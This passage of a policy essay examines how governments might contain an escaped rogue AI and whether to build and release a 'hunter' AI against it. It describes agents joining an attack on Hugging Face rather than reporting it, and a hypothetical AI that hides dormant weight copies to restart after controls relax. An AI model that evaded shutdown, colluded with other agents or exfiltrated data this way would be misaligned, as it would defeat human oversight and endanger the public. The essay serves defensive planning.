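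Researchers have also set up hotlines through which agents can report one another, two of which the Austrian newspaper Heute describes. The AI Contact Hotline is for agents that can request a web page but have no general internet access. They put their message in the request. The AI Agent Hotline is for agents with full access. It also offers instructions that developers can copy into their agents, which tell the agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access or stolen logins.

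The hotlines had received three reports, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face, which is too few to judge whether the hotlines work. Google DeepMind has found that agents can report other agents' misconduct, according to Heute, but most of the July agents that knew about the attack on Hugging Face joined it. A rogue AI could also flood a hotline with false reports. And if an isolated agent can send a warning through a web request, it can probably send stolen data the same way, so developers would have to decide whether the warning justifies weakening the agent's isolation.

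### Containment without eradication

Gruetzemacher proposes a framework for scaling containment measures to the danger. He considers only catastrophic losses of control, and first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useful only in the first case. The only way to deal with the second is to prevent it by preparing beforehand.

He then separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists people, from accidental ones, in which many systems interact too quickly or people have come to depend on them too much. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which work automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall sharply. Gruetzemacher thinks that AI circuit breakers should fail safe, so that damage to the mechanism causes a disconnection.

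An adversarial incident calls for deliberate escalation, with higher levels of authority approving each step. He describes three classes:

- **Class 0** includes closer monitoring and the isolation of individual systems, up to one data centre.
- **Class 1** includes restrictions on networks and on groups of data centres.
- **Class 2** includes the emergency shutdown of power or factories, which could harm billions of people.

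Authorities would move to a higher class only when the expected damage from the AI was about as great as the damage from the shutdown. They would keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher treats the removal of surviving copies, which he calls threat neutralisation, as a separate step, because restoring services too early could let the AI regain its original position. In his example, a rogue AI leaves a dormant copy by splitting its weights across many household devices and installing a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the model and gives it a prompt prepared in advance. The restarted AI would also have information about how its first attempt failed.

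The example would require a lot of preparation, and Gruetzemacher accepts that such a scattered model would run very slowly, as the one on Anthropic's linked television boxes did. But the AI would need the household devices only to store its weights until it could reach better hardware.

Vermeer proposed his hunter/killer AI for containment, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for neutralisation, because other measures could cut off power, networks or hardware faster. People have more time to supervise a hunter during neutralisation, so a fast, independent one is less necessary. The case for relying on narrow tools alone is also weaker at that stage, because they are better at stopping known activity than at finding an inactive copy.

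People could also remove the remaining copies without a hunter, but more slowly. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres could restart in a "safe mode" for checks before returning to normal. Owners could bring back one network at a time, rebuild its servers from clean copies and search its disks for model files. Replacing the infected computers and network equipment would be the surest method, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the AI had nearly caused human extinction.

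Preparation could make a long period of containment easier to bear. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power so that leaders are more willing to order a shutdown. He also wants power plants to have physical off-switches that nobody can override through a computer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent AI would face the limits of computation and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences like these, if they worked, would also protect people from a criminal, state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

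### RAND's exercises and the problem of attribution

Shutdown powers are of little use if leaders cannot agree on what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior US officials advising the president. About a third were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

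In the first part of each two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and started taking over factories.

Attribution was the main obstacle in the first part. If China had attacked, participants wanted a forceful response that would deter it from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, and wrongly blaming China could have lost them the partner they most needed. Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days to connect the July attack with its source, which is longer than the participants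 had.

They identified some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They wanted a detailed plan, contacts at the companies that make the systems, and experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly.

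Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second part. Their view is a useful warning about preparation, but it is little evidence of how likely containment is to succeed, because RAND wrote the scenario so that early containment had already failed, and the participants discussed options without testing any technical tools.

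### When people and narrow tools are enough

People do not need a hunter if the rogue AI still depends on something they control, such as its developer's servers or hardware rented from a hosting company, and they notice it in time. If one copy appears and the number doubles every two days, there will be about 32 copies after 10 days, the median time that enterprises take to detect an intrusion. A small team could probably trace those and call the owners of the machines. After 20 days there would be about 1,000 copies, possibly in dozens of countries. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that ordinary security tools may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

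Responders must also be able to keep their measures in place until owners have checked the affected machines. A company can leave a stolen password cancelled forever and can usually manage without one suspect server for weeks, but a country would suffer serious harm if it went without the internet for that long. The case for narrow tools is therefore strongest when responders know enough to target specific accounts and machines.

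The hardest copies to deal with would be those that store their own weights on neglected machines, especially in countries whose authorities will not help. People could slow their spread by protecting other GPU servers and blocking suspicious traffic. But removing them would require the owner's cooperation, a government willing to act, or a program that could enter the machine without either.

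## Deciding whether to build and release a hunter

Some copies of a rogue AI may sit on machines that no owner or government will clear, but sending a hunter after them could do more harm than leaving them alone. Governments must decide whether to build a hunter in advance and, separately, whether to release one during a crisis. If they haven't built one in advance, leaders can release only a hunter put together in a hurry. Having one ready gives them a better-tested option, but also makes it harder for them to hold back from using it.

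### A test for release

The following test is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Let *p0* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody releases the hunter, and *p1* the probability if somebody releases it and it behaves as intended. Let *q* be the probability of an equally bad catastrophe that the hunter itself adds. The total risk after release is *p1* + *q*, so release helps only if:

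q < p0 − p1

If *p0* is 20% and *p1* is 12%, *q* must be below 8 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on what people would do without the hunter. Suppose the risk is 20% if they do nothing and 14% with the best response using narrow tools. The hunter then improves on the real alternative by only 2 points, so *q* must be below 2. A hunter that added a 5% risk would be better than doing nothing but worse than the narrow response.

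*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists some measures that belong in that narrow response, such as tracing and shutting off the hardware a rogue AI runs on, and campaigning to persuade people not to cooperate with it. It also says that tracing might be impossible. If so, the narrow response would be weaker and *p0* would be higher, but *p1* would rise too, because a hunter has to find the same machines.

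Of the three numbers, *q* is the least known. Responders could roughly estimate *p0* from how many copies they have found and how fast the number is growing, and rehearsals would provide some evidence about *p1*. They have no comparable evidence for *q*, which covers the hunter escaping its operators, the rogue AI taking it over, and another country mistaking it for an attack. Vermeer names loss of control as a risk of such tools but does not estimate it.

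Operators can't estimate *q* from experience in time either. If every release carried the same risk, they would need 36 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that *q* was below 8%, and 149 to be equally confident that it was below 2%. Before the first crisis they will have none, so their estimate would have to rest on rehearsals and on other checks, which face the verification regress.

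The test also leaves out smaller harms. If the hunter were certain to do damage 1% as bad as the catastrophe, for example by breaking hospital and company servers, the limit on *q* in the second example would fall from 2 points to 1.

### Pressure to release an unverified hunter

Fear of the rogue AI would probably raise leaders' estimates of *p0*, because they would see the damage and hear about copies without knowing how many there were. They might also expect more blame for failing to fight a catastrophe than for causing one with a tool they had released in good faith.

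Overestimating *p0* can make a dangerous hunter look acceptable. In the first example, a hunter that behaves as intended removes 40% of the risk. If it removes the same share at any level of risk, raising the estimate of *p0* from 20% to 40% doubles the limit on *q* from 8 percentage points to 16, even though the hunter is no safer.

Warnings from experts could add to the pressure. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He may be right, but he was describing what agents could do in general. In a real incident, *p0* would depend on what the escaped AI was doing and how far it had spread.

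Timing makes the problem worse because leaders could be most willing to release a hunter when it can achieve the least. A hunter works best while there are few copies of the rogue AI, but narrow tools are also most likely to be enough then. Later, *p0* rises, but so does *p1*, because the copies may multiply faster than the hunter can remove them.

A government could reduce this pressure by deciding before a crisis how much risk from the hunter it would accept. The builders would know the hunter best, but they would also have the most reason to believe in it, so the government could ask other people to estimate *q*.

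Operators could also release the hunter in stages. They could start on machines whose owners have agreed, let the hunter isolate copies of the rogue AI but not delete them, and extend its powers after checking the results. US Army Cyber Command already introduces its AI agents gradually. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that soldiers watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks each agent may do unsupervised. That process suits daily work on a friendly network, but in an outbreak that doubled every two days, each three-day check would let the number of copies almost triple.

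### Building one early

The main argument for building a hunter in advance is that a hurried one would be more likely to have faults like the one in Welchia's scanner. Starting early would give builders time to find them and governments time to agree on who may order a release. Vermeer concludes that one country acting alone at short notice would run serious risks and probably fail, so he wants governments to plan and coordinate beforehand. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends dedicated teams with resources already in place, and an isolated machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions.

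But most of these preparations don't require a finished hunter. Governments could build the test network and the detectors, sign the agreements and collect the emergency contacts, all of which would also help people using narrow tools. They could leave out the part that breaks into machines without permission, which would be the most dangerous part to keep in storage. If they needed that part in a crisis, they would have to build it under pressure, but the other preparations would already be in place.

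A complete hunter would be another dangerous system that somebody could steal. Criminals already use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams use to imitate attacks, and its maker has had to work with police to remove them. A stolen hunter could do more damage than Cobalt Strike in unskilled hands, because it would choose its own methods of attack.

A hunter would also need to be replaced often. Its builders could not know which model would escape, so they would have to keep the hunter more capable than all the likely ones, perhaps by moving it to a new model several times a year. They would want the strongest model available and would have a reason to hide how strong it was. A programme meant to protect people from advanced AI could therefore speed up the development of advanced AI, out of public view.

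Having a hunter ready might also make developers less careful, if they expected a government to contain their rogue systems. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, who calls the label "rogue" a dangerous way of deflecting blame. He is referring to companies whose agents have broken into other organisations, and a government hunter would give those companies another way to shift responsibility for their own failures.

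A stored hunter carries some risk every year but is useful only if a suitable crisis occurs. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which leaders would release it. Suppose also that release would cut the risk of catastrophe from 14% to 12%, but the hunter itself would add 1 point, for a net gain of 1 point. The expected benefit is 2% of 1%, or one in 5,000 per year. Building the hunter is worthwhile only if the yearly chance that it causes an equal catastrophe before any release, through theft or escape, is below one in 5,000. If the alternative were doing nothing, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the limit would be about one in 700.

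Money and talent spent on a hunter cannot be spent on other defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make itself more resilient and avoid an all-out race for the most advanced AI. They write about rivalry between states, but their reasoning applies here too, because better-protected servers would remain useful even if someone else had the strongest AI.

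### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio anticipated several of these problems in his 2023 essay, where he proposed that a network of laboratories in different democracies develop defensive AI. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. They would be independent, non-profit and mostly publicly funded, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. They would still work with member countries' security agencies to deploy the defences.

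An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and possibly pool their computing power. Bengio wants to link it to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries do not hold all the power.

He prefers non-profits because a company would need to satisfy investors and might keep important discoveries to itself. He also doesn't want one government in charge, since it could use the technology against its opponents or stop being democratic. Having several laboratories would protect against this. If one of them created a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable to oppose it, as long as all of them had shared their progress.

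Sharing research also has risks. A rogue AI created inside the network might know the confidential methods that the other laboratories would use against it, and the laboratories' defences may have the same flaws. A network also gives thieves more laboratories to steal from. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2% chance per year of having its system stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 10%. Bengio's design protects better against the abuse of power than against theft.

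The network would also have to combine secrecy with outside checks. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio later suggested that methods for evaluating risks and building technical guardrails be shared worldwide, which would make everyone safer, and that advances in capability be kept secret, because sharing them would increase the dangers. He accepts that the two kinds of work overlap, because an AI that predicts harm better makes a better guardrail but is also more capable.

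The laboratories could publish the limits on a hunter's actions, the rules for releasing it and the procedures for testing it. They could keep its detection and break-in methods secret but let examiners with security clearance from other member countries inspect them. However, a small group of approved examiners will probably miss mistakes that a larger research community would find, and countries outside the network would have to take the group's word. Bengio notes that there is no reliable way yet to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty, though he hopes that mechanisms built into AI chips could provide one.

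Even close allies have had trouble sharing access to AI models. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar. The UK's AI Security Institute has since resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Governments would probably be more reluctant to show one another a secret program for breaking into computers than to share access to commercial models, so a network would need to agree on the terms of inspection before it built anything.

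### Permission to act on foreign machines

Nobody currently has the authority to send a hunter everywhere a rogue AI might go. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems it occupies. A court warrant for a clean-up applies only within the country that issued it. Gruetzemacher says that responding to an AI established around the world will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. The UN Security Council could in principle authorise action across borders, but any of its five permanent members could veto it, and the AI's copies would keep multiplying during the debate.

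Countries could instead agree in advance on who may approve a hunter's entry into machines on their territory. Alternatively, each country could run the hunter on its own networks, using shared detectors. Governments would probably find this easier to accept, because no foreign program would enter their systems. But neither arrangement would reach copies of a rogue AI in a country that refused to take part, where narrow tools could do the least to replace a hunter.

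Sending a hunter into another country's networks without permission could look like an attack. If the participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe had released a hunter into Chinese networks before they knew who had attacked them, China could reasonably have taken it for retaliation. A hunter would be less alarming than the nuclear explosions in space that Vermeer discusses, but if it entered a military network or a power grid, the other government might respond before finding out what it was for.

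A planned US Army weapon would make a hunter even harder to recognise. In a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command wants AI agents that can enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and "neutralize" the targets. Help Net Security reports that this can mean disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The agents would then erase themselves, ideally before the victim noticed. A foreign government that found one on a server could not easily tell it from a hunter.

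A hunter's operators could try to make the difference visible by having it carry a digital signature naming the government responsible and leave the machine's owner a full record of its actions. But the rogue AI could read the signature and record too, so openness towards other governments would make the hunter easier to evade.

A hunter can also cause harm on the way to its target. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asks whether an ECHOTRIBBLE agent might take down an American water utility while passing through it, because an adversary had placed its own controls there. A rogue AI could deliberately choose such a place.

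Building a hunter in secret could provoke a reaction even if nobody released it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. A secret programme that needed the world's most capable model would look much like such an attempt, and a rival might sabotage the programme before anyone needed the hunter.

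### What governments and developers have announced

By December 2026, no government or AI developer had announced a programme to build a hunter for escaped AI. Several governments were developing AI agents for cyber-defence or attack, and some of that work could contribute to a hunter.

The US government's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents quickly for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The Army's Task Force Lexington has been building agents since April to run, defend and attack networks. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* describes plans for them to hunt within the Defense Department's own network. Their commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the Army had not let any agent take risks on its own behalf. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use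 of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that a separate effort, Project Griffin, aims for agents that detect and respond to malicious activity autonomously. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army expected to choose two in October.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has a blueprint for a national defence system whose agents would look for threats to critical infrastructure. ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* reports that the agency hopes to have it running within five years. The British government is also more explicit about loss of control, and said in October that serious incidents involving AI agents could unfold faster than existing emergency procedures can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. Three public bodies are working on ways to respond to and contain such incidents, but the government has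 given few details and has not said that it would send an AI after escaped copies.

| Programme | Purpose | How it differs from a hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington | Run, defend and attack networks | People supervise all the agents' work |
| Project Griffin | Detect intrusions and respond autonomously | Covers only the Army's own networks |
| GCHQ's national defence system | Find threats to critical infrastructure | Still a plan, with no announced role against escaped AI |
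| British work on agent incidents | Respond to and contain them | No hunter announced |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Disable or delete targets, mainly on adversaries' networks | The Army chooses the targets, and they are not escaped AI |

Developers have concentrated on controlling their own agents, as in OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown. Some also advise the military. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies joined an Army exercise in April on using agents against continuous cyberattacks. The exercise simulated a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, and the article does not mention an escaped AI.

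ECHOTRIBBLE's intended function comes closest to a hunter's, and its specification calls for minimal human oversight. According to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, the Army considered 65 proposals, and five companies presented theirs in early October. The Army selected one candidate for a future contract on October 8. There is no public evidence of a working tool, and Army Cyber Command did not answer a journalist's questions about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.
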